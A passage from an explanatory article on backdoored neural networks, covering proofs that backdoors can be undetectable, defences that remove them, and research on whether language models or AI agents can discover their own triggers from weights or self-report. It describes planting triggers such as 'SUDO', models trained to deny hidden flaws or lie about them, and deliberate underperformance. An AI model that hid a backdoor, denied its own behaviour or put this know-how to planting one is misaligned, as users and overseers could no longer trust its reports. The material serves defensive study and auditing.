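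$$\tilde w_j=w_j+\eta_j+\xi_j\,s$$

where $\eta_j$ is random noise spread over all the weights and $\xi_j$ is a random number that sets the strength of the planted signal. The trigger is a faint pattern over the picture, which the attacker has optimised to push the network's internal state along the first secret direction. Each altered layer passes the push on to the next, and the last one directs it to the class the attacker wants.

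The backdoored model is compared with a clean reference model, whose weights $w_j+\eta_j$ include the noise but not the signal. Telling the two apart means deciding whether some random vectors vary slightly more along an unknown sparse direction, a problem called sparse PCA detection. If a layer has 512 inputs and the direction uses 22 of them, there are about $2\times10^{38}$ possible sets of 22. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut to checking them all, but researchers widely believe there is none for a related problem, finding a hidden group of mutual acquaintances in a large random network of people.

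Under this assumption, the theorem guarantees that any efficient test's advantage in distinguishing the backdoored model from the reference goes to zero as the layers get wider, even if the test uses all the weights. The planted signal must be weak enough compared with the noise, and the noise must be too small to change the classifier's answers, which requires the top class to have a clear lead on nearly all inputs. This guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures because the theorem gives no rate at which the advantage shrinks, so a buyer can't use it to judge how safe a layer of a particular size is.

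Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of network, including ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer, using three image datasets for each. Average attack success rates ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%. Some of this success came from the optimised pattern itself, which fooled one of the networks without a backdoor 28.6% of the time.

Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12 across the nine combinations. Guessing would produce about the same result, because the researchers ignored the sign of each gap and tested only ten pairs of models per combination. A detector that flagged 30% of all models at random would score about 0.16.

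In some cases, simply measuring accuracy on clean pictures would have worked better. On pictures of house numbers, ResNet-18's reference model classified 94.3% of clean pictures correctly, but the backdoored version averaged only 85.2%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told them apart. This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers, but it shows that the guarantee may not hold for networks of ordinary size. Measuring accuracy would have been less likely to expose the backdoored vision transformer. On small photographs of objects, its accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, and the trigger worked 99.6% of the time.

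The choice of reference model also matters. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must accept the noisy model because it computes the same function as the original. They prove this equivalence only for inputs on which the top class has a clear lead, and in their tests the two models agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of pictures. The theorem also doesn't show that the noise itself is undetectable, so a cautious website could reject models with unexplained noise in their last layers, though it would turn away some harmless ones.

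For the same reason, a buyer who has a trusted copy of the original can still detect the change by comparing the two. Subtracting the original weights leaves $\eta_j+\xi_j s$, but the buyer can't tell whether this is only noise or also contains a backdoor.

### When a defender can still win

A defender may only need to recognise the trigger when it arrives, without deciding beforehand whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses a function $f$ that answers yes or no, then receives a random trigger $x^*$ and produces a second function $f^*$. This function must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but disagree with $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

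With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the attacker's class of functions is. The defender uses the suspect function to label a sample of random inputs, learns a fresh function from them and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 1,000 has at most a 0.1% chance of including an affected one, so the fresh function almost certainly doesn't learn the backdoor. Repeating this and taking a majority vote reduces the remaining errors. Haselhorst and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they train copies of suspect language models.

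If an efficient program can learn the class of functions, an efficient defender can win too. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning, as with decision trees. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a rule that applies to very few inputs can only come after many questions. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 questions or more, so the defender can flag any input that does.

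Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for functions as general as ordinary computer programs, if indistinguishability obfuscation and standard cryptography are secure. The attacker obfuscates a program that treats the trigger as a special case, so that nobody can see the special case is there. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, although a trained network could be hard to understand in a less formal sense.

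The game also restricts the attacker by requiring the backdoor to work for a randomly chosen trigger. A real attacker can choose the trigger, and if the game allowed that, the defender could lose even when the functions are very simple.

### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to remove a backdoor without detecting it, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. It illustrates the method with a faulty calculator that adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and asks the calculator for $x+u$, then $y-u$, then the sum of the two results, in which $u$ cancels out. All three steps are right at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat the process and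 take the most common answer.

The same approach can protect a model. The defender queries the model on random inputs whose answers together determine the answer for the input that matters, without ever querying that input directly. If an attacker has tampered with the answers to a few chosen inputs, the defender is very unlikely to query any of them, so the tampering is very unlikely to affect the result. This works however well the backdoor is hidden, because the defender doesn't need the weights.

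However, this approach works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. The proofs cover cases where the answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody knows, for example, how to split a request for a web server into random requests whose answers combine into the right program. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

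The 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describes a less demanding method, which runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This neutralises triggers that make small changes to the input, provided the defender knows roughly how small. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers to all the inputs near a chosen one.

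Fine-tuning is cruder and comes with no guarantee, but it sometimes removed Sparse Backdoor. Fine-tuning ResNet-18 on a few hundred clean pictures reduced the backdoor's success rate on house numbers from 80.4% to 3.1%. The vision transformer's backdoor, however, still worked more than 99% of the time on the small photographs after fine-tuning.

### A model that examines itself

When the conditions of a white-box theorem hold, its limit applies to every efficient examiner, including a person with a scanner, an AI agent with the checkpoint and the backdoored model itself. The backdoored model gains no advantage from running on the weights, because the theorem already assumes the examiner can see all of them. A more capable model might invent better tests, but the theorem still applies if those tests are efficient.

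This limit is largely hypothetical for the language models people use today. The proofs that don't rely on obfuscation cover particular kinds of network, and Choudhary and colleagues ran their tests only on image classifiers. The theorems are therefore unlikely to explain an agent's failure to find a backdoor in a language model, and finding one wouldn't contradict them.

An examiner may also have information that the theorems leave out, such as training records, a trusted copy or an input that contains the trigger. With a signature backdoor, the verification key is in the weights, so a model that found the key could recognise a trigger when it received one. It still couldn't create a new trigger and could only repeat a signed input that somebody had already sent.

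## Does a model know about its own backdoor?

A language model that only exchanges text with a user can't read its own weights. If the user asks whether it has a backdoor, the model continues the text as it would after any other question.

When a model is asked whether it has a backdoor, the planted weights also help produce the answer. Without the trigger, though, they usually have so little effect that there is hardly any unusual activity for the model to detect. The model could report the backdoor only if the training that planted it had also changed the model's output about itself.

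### Why learning the rule doesn't teach the trigger

Shen and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on pairs of a prompt $c$ and a response $r$, with the usual loss

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(r_t\mid c,\,r_{<t})$$

where $r_t$ is the response's token number $t$ and $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. In a poisoned pair, the trigger is in $c$ and the payload is $r$. Gradient descent makes the payload more likely after the trigger. Nothing in the loss makes the trigger more likely after the payload, or after a question about it.

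A person who learned that "SUDO" makes a model obey could also say which word makes it obey, but language models often can't reverse a fact like this. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this failure with invented celebrities. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", using 30 facts with 30 wordings each. The largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked about the description, but gave the right description only 0.1% of the time when asked about the name. For another set of facts, in which the name had come first in training, the researchers asked for the name and found that the model gave the correct one no higher a probability than a random name from the same data.

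Another of their experiments is closer to a backdoor because it used rules about how to respond. Llama models learned some rules in the form "Answer this question with this answer" and others in the form "Answer with this when you see this question". The models followed more than 80% of the first kind but less than 7% of the second, which put the answer before the question.

The reversal curse applies only to what a model learned in training. If "A is B" is in the prompt, models can easily conclude that B is A, so a model that had just read a report about its own backdoor could state the trigger. The curse is also weaker for well-known facts, which appear in both orders in the training data. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Someone who plants a backdoor has no reason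 to publish the trigger in both orders.

A model's weights can hold a record of the trigger even if the model can't answer a question about it. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues recovers triggers by getting models to recite poisoned examples, which a model can do in the original order.

### The odds of guessing

If the model has no usable memory of the trigger, it has to guess. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows

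$$(10^5)^5=10^{25}$$

sequences of five tokens, so a random guess has one chance in $10^{25}$ of being exactly right. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take about 300 trillion years, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

A search is much more likely to succeed if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. If any three of the five tokens in the right order were enough, ten of the $10^{15}$ possible three-token sequences would work, or one in $10^{14}$. A search at the same speed would still take about 3,000 years. If any single token were enough, five of the 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would work, and trying every token would take 100 seconds.

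A model guessing at its own trigger favours ordinary words and phrases. This makes it more likely than random guessing to find a trigger like the current year, but less likely to find a meaningless string. A model that answers a single question in a chat also can't test its guess.

### Asking the model

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied what models say about behaviour they have learned only from examples. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in some experiments Llama-3.1, on data that showed a behaviour but never described it. In one dataset, the model always picked the riskier option in economic decisions, and words like "risk" never appeared. In another, it wrote insecure code. In a third, it steered long conversations to get the user to say a particular word.

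Afterwards, the risk-taking models described themselves with words like "bold" and "reckless", and a model that had learned to write insecure code described its code as insecure. The prompts contained no examples of the models' behaviour, so the answers must have come from the fine-tuning.

The researchers then made versions of these models that showed the behaviour only when a trigger was present. Without showing the trigger, they asked each model a multiple-choice question about whether its behaviour depended on one, and measured the probability it gave each option.

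A model might say yes just because its training data contained odd strings. To rule that out, the researchers trained control models on nearly the same data, with the same triggers but no connection between trigger and behaviour. The backdoored models gave significantly different answers from the controls in four of five settings, which covered all three tasks. This is good evidence that fine-tuning a model on a backdoor can affect what it says about itself.

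It is less useful for checking a particular model. A raised probability of "yes" is only meaningful compared with a control, which someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't have. Betley and colleagues also found that the models tended to pick the right trigger from a list when the question described the behaviour, but the researchers had to know the trigger to include it in the list.

The models could not supply the trigger themselves when given requests such as "Tell me a prompt that causes you to write malicious code". The researchers suspected that the reversal curse was the cause. After they added some examples in reversed order to the training data, the models could state their triggers.

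Even the yes-or-no result may not hold for other models. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger was present and play safe otherwise. The backdoor worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. But when the researchers asked about it, the backdoored models did worse than the original model, which had no backdoor to report. This may be because Gemma 3 12B is fairly small. Training the model to play safe whenever the trigger was absent might also have made it less likely to report something as unsafe as a backdoor.

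### Training a model to name its trigger

The reversed examples are a form of reverse training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues proposed this method as a general remedy for the reversal curse in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They trained models on ordinary text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. For a backdoor, swapping the prompt and the response is enough. The model receives the response and learns to write the prompt that led to it, which in a poisoned example contains the trigger.

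In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Shen and colleagues tested whether this is enough for smaller models. They planted "SUDO" in a Llama model with 8 billion weights and "Current year: 2024" in a Qwen coding model with 7 billion. Each model then read an explanation of backdoors and a request that contained no trigger, and had to propose what its own trigger might be. For a guess $s'$ and a true trigger $s$, the awareness score is

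$$\frac{|s'\cap s|}{|s'\cup s|}$$

which is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in both together. Counting whole words, the guess "SUDO please" would score 1/2 for the trigger "SUDO". The researchers took the best of up to 200 guesses for each request and averaged over 100 requests.

Both models scored 0 after ordinary poisoning, and 0.02 and 0.042 after reversal training. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models may not reason well enough, and that the backdoors in this study were more complex than those in earlier work.

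They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and software adds it to ten requests that should produce the payload if the guess is right, such as harmful requests for a jailbreak backdoor. A frozen copy of the model answers them, and another language model judges the answers. If $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten that produce the payload, the reward is

$$R=\frac{R_{\text{ASR}}+R_{\text{ASR}}\,R_{\text{length}}}{2}$$

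$R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for a single token, falls steadily to about one half at 20 tokens, and then drops quickly towards zero. Because the second term includes $R_{\text{ASR}}$, a short guess that works on none of the requests gets no reward. A three-token guess that works on all ten requests has a length score of 0.95 and gets a total reward of 0.975.

Early in training, the Llama model generated "fake weight loss drug", which scored 0.09. Later it generated "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", which is only partly right but scored 0.833. Eventually it generated "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975. Partial triggers therefore let the model improve its guesses step by step, which the one in $10^{25}$ odds of guessing the exact trigger don't account for.

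At first, nearly every guess scored close to zero, so training had little to reinforce. The researchers saved the most promising guesses and reused them in later rounds. In four of the five backdoors they tested, the reward then jumped, in one case reaching about 0.8 within the first 20 or so steps. The coding model's reward rose more gradually because it kept finding ordinary phrases that also made it write vulnerable code, and those phrases received some reward too. By the end, the best of five guesses scored between 0.54 and 1.00 on average, compared with at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning.

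The model with the lowest awareness score wrote gibberish when its prompt contained a certain character ten times. It proposed five repetitions of the character as the trigger, which was also enough to produce the gibberish. A model can therefore score low on awareness and still propose a trigger that works.

### How much of this is the model's own knowledge?

The procedure works as a search, even though the sudden jump looks like self-discovery. The model suggests triggers, an outside program tests them on a copy of the model, and training makes the model more likely to suggest the ones that work. In that respect it resembles trigger inversion, except that the suspect model chooses what to try.

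However, the model's guesses weren't random. In one run without the store of past guesses, the model produced the correct trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", 13 times before training settled on a worse guess. A run contains about 8,000 guesses under the settings Shen and colleagues list for their main experiments. A random search would almost certainly never find that phrase in 8,000 tries, so the weights must have held information about it. That information most likely came from the reversal training, in which the model practised writing prompts that contained the trigger. When the researchers left that stage out, reinforcement learning failed.

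This limits how widely the method can be used. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need to know the payload, because the reward has to measure it. The defender also needs the poisoned training data in order to reverse it, but doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned. An AI company that lets customers supply fine-tuning data has this data, but someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't.

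A defender with the training data might sometimes do better to search it directly than to rely on the model's guesses. In the "SUDO" experiment, 1,000 of the 10,000 original examples paired a harmful request with a helpful answer, and all of those requests contained the trigger, so anyone looking for harmful answers would have found the trigger. That search would fail for the clean-label jailbreak, because all the poisoned questions and answers are harmless. The model's guesses are more useful in that case.

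Shen and colleagues used the recovered triggers in two ways. They retrained each model to behave properly when the suspected triggers were present, and they gave the list of triggers to a separate language model that screened incoming prompts. The attack success rates are for prompts with the real trigger.

| Payload | Success before retraining | Success after retraining | Accuracy of the prompt filter |
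|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.4% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Ignores the limits in its system prompt | 85.4% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
| Answers harmful requests (clean-label) | 67.3% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
| Writes gibberish | 100% | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Writes vulnerable code | 53.6% | 0% | 100% |

Retraining with the guesses made before reinforcement learning hardly helped in most cases, and the gibberish backdoor still worked every time. After retraining with triggers from a standard search method, the backdoors still worked between 36% and 100% of the time. BEEAR, a method that searches the model's internal representations instead of its vocabulary, did about as well or better on two of the five backdoors, but it cut one model's score on a general knowledge test from 39.7% to 11.9%.

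The self-reported triggers also had a drawback. After retraining, the clean-label model's score on a test for unnecessary refusals fell from 86.8% to 70.4%. Of the four detectors tested, the new filter performed best on three backdoors, where the older detectors were close to chance. An existing detector called BEAT was slightly better on the other two.

### Behaviours are easier to report than triggers

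Other researchers have trained models to describe themselves without testing each answer on a copy. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They made thousands of altered models, each of which brought up a particular topic, such as basketball, only when the user's message began with the right three-digit code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models to name the topic, then tested it on 100 others.

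The adapter's answers averaged 4.76 with one Qwen model, on a five-point scale for closeness to the real topic. When asked directly what they had learned, the same altered models averaged 1.21. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data.

The researchers then trained an adapter to name the code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test cases right for any of the five base models. Random guessing would have produced about half a correct answer on average in 500 tries, so the adapter had apparently learned nothing about the codes.

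Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a short computer program that scrambles its input and prints "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it can print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could take impractically long. Similarly, a model only has to produce a version of its hidden behaviour to describe it, but to state the trigger it has to run its trigger detector backwards. They call this explanation partly speculative.

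Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a similar adapter on a much wider range of behaviours. They tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models whose makers had trained them not to admit their hidden flaws. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 correctly described their flaws at least some of the time.

But the trigger was again harder to uncover. Nine other models answered harmful requests when the user wrote them in a secret cipher. For seven of them, the adapter revealed at least once that the model would comply with harmful requests, but it never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had never learned to write. This fits the loss function above, which is computed only on the response.

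### Introspection or inference?

A model could describe its behaviour correctly without examining itself. If it has written insecure code earlier in a conversation, it can read that code and draw the same conclusion as any other reader. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model's report about itself has to depend on internal information that isn't available from the input. Philosophers call this privileged access. Second, the model has to represent something about its own internal states, rather than just use them as it does for every task.

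The reports about risk-taking seem to have a simpler explanation. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly added the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state whatever the text was:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the state in one layer, $v$ is the direction of the change and $\alpha$ is its size. For a model trained to be careful, the tokens closest to $v$ included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. Turning up one general concept makes the model choose the safe option and also call itself cautious when asked. The model doesn't have to look at its own behaviour to describe itself this way.

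In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) got the same kind of result for insecure code. A very small change to a single layer produced correct self-descriptions in 85% of answers, and a single steering vector did so in 87%. The directions for risk-taking and insecure code barely overlapped, though they should overlap if the model had one general mechanism for examining itself. Removing one direction from the other also made almost no difference. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning gives the model separate "self-aware personas" instead of a unified awareness.

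Models can describe their traits but not their triggers, possibly because a backdoor has little effect on a model's state until the trigger appears. A permanent tendency to take risks affects that state all the time, including when the model answers questions about itself. Researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and the significant differences that Betley and colleagues measured suggest that some backdoors leave a weak signal.

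There is some evidence that models have privileged access to facts about themselves, but it is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses another of Song's tests, in which models reported their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. After writing a "crazy" sentence, they usually reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, because they were judging from the text, which anyone could do.

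Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran the most direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added the activity associated with a concept to a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed anything. In some trials, it answered yes and named the concept. Because the change was internal, the model couldn't have identified it from the prompt.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with two large open models and 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected an injected concept in up to 53.9% of the trials with usable answers, but named the right one in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple." Neither model reported an injection in the 80 trials without one. But at one of the more reliable layers, Qwen also answered yes in 16.3% of trials when the researchers injected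 a concept and asked whether Donald Trump was putting thoughts into a cow. The rate was higher for the real question, so the researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but usually can't identify what it is.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models even recognise tampering specifically. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone altering its internal state. Four open models often called this an injection, even when the instructions explained the difference. A model that responds to anything unusual would pass Lindsey's test without monitoring itself in any deeper sense.

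All these injections were active while the model answered, so they should be easier to notice than a backdoor whose trigger is absent. If a model can notice unusual internal activity, that ability would be more likely to help once the trigger has appeared. Even then, the model might not be able to identify the cause.

### What a "no" is worth

A denial is evidence against a backdoor only to the extent that backdoored models deny having one less often than clean models do. In terms of odds,

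$$\frac{P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{"no"})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{"no"})}=\frac{P(\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{clean})}\times\frac{P(\text{"no"}\mid\text{backdoor})}{P(\text{"no"}\mid\text{clean})}$$

Shenoy and colleagues found that Qwen models with various planted behaviours described them correctly less than 10% of the time without an adapter, and that larger models did no better. Suppose one model in 100 on a website has a backdoor, 10% of backdoored models answer "yes" when asked whether they have one, and clean models always answer "no". A "no" would then lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.9%.

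Whoever plants a backdoor can remove even this small effect by training the model to deny having one. Two of the AuditBench models never admitted their behaviour under direct questioning, and a "no" from a model like that leaves the probability at 1%. A model that did know about its backdoor could also lie about it, as Betley and colleagues point out, and the user would have no way to tell the lie from a sincere denial.

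Training a model to confess makes a "no" somewhat more informative, but it also produces false confessions. The adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training data to models that don't have them. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that did this, and in 15.8% of answers from other flawed models. If those rates held in general and one model in 100 deliberately underperformed, a single "yes" would raise the probability that a given model does so from 1% to only about 2%.

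A model's answer is much more useful if it names a specific trigger than if it is just "no", because anyone can put the trigger into a prompt and see whether the payload appears. Someone who gets a "no" has nothing to test and still has to examine the model's training data, weights or behaviour.

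## Can an AI agent find a backdoor when given the weights?

An agent that can open files could inspect its model's weights instead of relying on what training taught the model about itself, but it needs access to the file that contains them. When somebody runs a commercial agent on a laptop, only the harness is on the laptop. The harness sends text to the company's servers, where the weights are, and receives text back, so the agent wouldn't find the weights even if it searched the whole disk.

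An open-weight model can run on the user's own hardware. Zeng and colleagues note that two widely used agent frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, support this and by default let the agent run commands on the computer. Unless the user prevents it, such an agent could open the checkpoint it runs on. Engineers at an AI company can give an agent any checkpoint they like.

### Weight-space programming

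In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, could read and change the weights of other networks by following instructions in plain language. They call this weight-space programming. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, points out that Astra had more help in some experiments than in others:

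| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game that a small network plays | The weights as text, with labels for the inputs | Correct for all four games |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | The game's code, but no tools | 517 points, compared with 25 for a trained network |
| Tell which of two language models flatters its users | The weights | Failed |
| The same | The weights and the models' attention patterns | Succeeded |
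| Stop a small language model from repeating itself | Python and the model's answers to maths problems | Score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The model in the last row was Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has about 800 million weights. It tended to get stuck in loops, and 93% of its answers on the maths test reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. According to an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), Astra traced the problem to a direction in two of the model's layers and corrected it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33.1%, and the model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 21% to 62.3%.

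Astra had removed an obstacle rather than taught the model any maths. When the researchers tried the same thing with Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself, the maths score didn't improve significantly. The successful repair session lasted about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business site Инк.

The failure with the flattering model is more relevant to backdoors. Flattery affects a model's ordinary conversations, yet Astra couldn't recognise it until it could see how the two models processed text. A backdoor should be even harder to recognise, because it doesn't affect ordinary conversations.

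### What Astra reads in a network

Within days, a team at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated some of the experiments. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, report that Astra's networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 points in three attempts. To check that Astra wasn't recalling a network from its training data, they asked it for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These averaged 515 points, while the network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version.

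Astra seems to work out a strategy first and then translate it into weights. Its Breakout network uses only 815 of the 20,486 available weights, and many of its units act as on-off switches. Goworek and colleagues gave the network to two agents, one based on Astra and one on Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to turn it back into an ordinary program without running the network. Both agents' programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

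An agent could probably find a backdoor in a network like this, because the trigger would turn into a readable "if" statement. But even a readable rule can be missed, as when a language model mostly failed to catch the malicious chat templates. Trained networks are also quite different from Astra's, because nearly all their weights are in use and a single function can be spread over many of them.

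When Astra examined trained networks, it got most of its information from the first layer. The game networks receive a grid of squares, with separate inputs for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. The weights for squares where nothing ever appears keep their small initial values, so the first layer amounts to a map of the game. A heatmap of it shows the paddle at the bottom of Breakout or the maze in Pac-Man.

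Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games of their own. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three attempts, but it wrongly concluded that the player caught moles by stepping on them. In a game about an asteroid falling towards a spaceship, it never detected that the ship was firing at the asteroid. Astra could work out where things were but mostly failed to work out what the player's actions did. A backdoor is a rule about what to do, so an auditor looking for one would need the kind of information that Astra missed.

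Ahmed found a similar pattern when he gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers as text. Each network had about 125,000 weights, and the model had no tools. It correctly found that one network's outputs fell into two groups (these were vehicles and animals), and it recognised the training data as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, the model still found the two groups, but every interpretation it gave of a pair of classes was wrong because it relied on the usual label order. It also mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on photographs of animals.

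An auditor that fills gaps this way is a poor tool for finding backdoors because it will tend to see the ordinary network it expects. Ahmed tested one model, mostly with single runs, and did not test Astra or weight editing.

### Search or understanding?

Astra might have found its repair to Qwen partly by trial and error, because it could run the model on maths problems and see whether a change helped. Matthew Honnibal, a critic whom Goworek and colleagues cite, points out that only three of the original experiments used raw weights alone. All the experiments on language models allowed Python.

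How the agent found the edit may not matter to a user who just wants a working model, but it matters when the agent is looking for a backdoor. Trial and error requires a result the agent can measure and improve. Qwen's repetition was visible in most of its answers, so the agent could tell when it was making progress. A model with a hidden backdoor gives normal answers before and after most changes, so the agent has nothing to measure.

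*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) presents 42 tasks that limit trial and error. The agents work in a sealed environment, without the usual software for running models. The test software checks for the sequence of calculations that running the network would require. A simple cap on computing power wouldn't work, because legitimate analysis of the weights can take more arithmetic than running the network. The test software also records every permitted run, and a suspicious attempt scores zero until a person has reviewed it.

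For each task, the score is

$$S=S^{+}\,e^{-2.23D}\,(1-0.1u)\left(1-0.1\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{budget}}}\right)$$

where $S^+$ is how much of the task the agent accomplished, $D$ is the damage to the network's other abilities, $u$ measures the size of the edit and $E$ is how much of the budget for running the network the agent used. Suppose an edit achieves 80% of the possible improvement, lowers other abilities by 10%, has an edit cost of 0.5 and uses up the whole budget for runs. It scores $0.8\times0.8\times0.95\times0.9\approx0.55$.

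These are the average scores for two of the five models tested. GPT-6.1-sol did only nine of the 13 repair tasks.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

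The scores for reading and writing are good evidence that agents can do more than search. But much of that success came on small networks, and no agent's repair of a language model came close to one found by gradient descent. Agents were also bad at telling whether a model lacked an ability or had something blocking it. The three Claude models did about as well as random guessing, and GPT-6.1-sol did worse. Finding a backdoor requires a similar judgement, since the agent has to decide from the weights whether the model has a behaviour the agent has never seen.

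Some of the scores may be too low. Marasini and colleagues had not yet reviewed any of the suspicious attempts, including 11 of Opus 5.5's 77 attempts, so these counted as zero. For half of the tasks, the reference solution also used information or methods that the agents didn't have.

### Looking for a poisoned model in plain text

Goworek and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could detect a backdoor from a model's weights. They trained small language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some to write gibberish after a trigger, following the method of Souly and colleagues. They then gave an agent the weights of one clean and one poisoned model as text files and asked it which was poisoned, without letting it run any code.

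When the poison had been present throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all ten attempts, using the same evidence each time. Some special tokens in the vocabulary hardly ever appear in normal text. In the clean model, the weights for these tokens still looked like the random numbers from the start of training, but in the poisoned model they had changed. Astra concluded that these tokens were the trigger.

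The weights showed traces of training on special tokens. The payload probably left them, because the gibberish in the poisoned documents was drawn from the whole vocabulary, including special tokens. A payload made of ordinary words, such as a terminal command, might not leave such traces. A clean model that had been trained on special tokens for an unrelated reason could also look poisoned.

The other poisoned model was a copy of the clean one with some extra training on poisoned text. Here Astra chose correctly in seven of ten attempts, and random guessing would do at least as well about 17% of the time. Astra usually claimed, wrongly, that the extra training had taught the model to stop writing early. It didn't find the trigger in either poisoned model.

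In a third test, Astra compared adapters and picked out the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases when it made the model lie or run a scam all the time. Guessing would do this well about 1% of the time if the cases were independent, but they all came from the same four adapters. When the adapter misbehaved only after a keyword, Astra was right in 13 of 32 cases at one setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one, no better than guessing. Astra didn't identify the keyword or the behaviour in any of these 64 attempts.

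Similarly, adapters that train a model to describe itself revealed permanent behaviours more readily than triggers. But the ban on running code made the agents' task unusually hard. Two models with 190 million weights each contain 380 million numbers. Another agent, based on Qwen3.8-27B, read about 10 million tokens in its longest attempts. If each number takes three tokens, that is less than 1% of the weights. With a program, an agent could scan all of them in minutes.

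### The agent that found Lazarus

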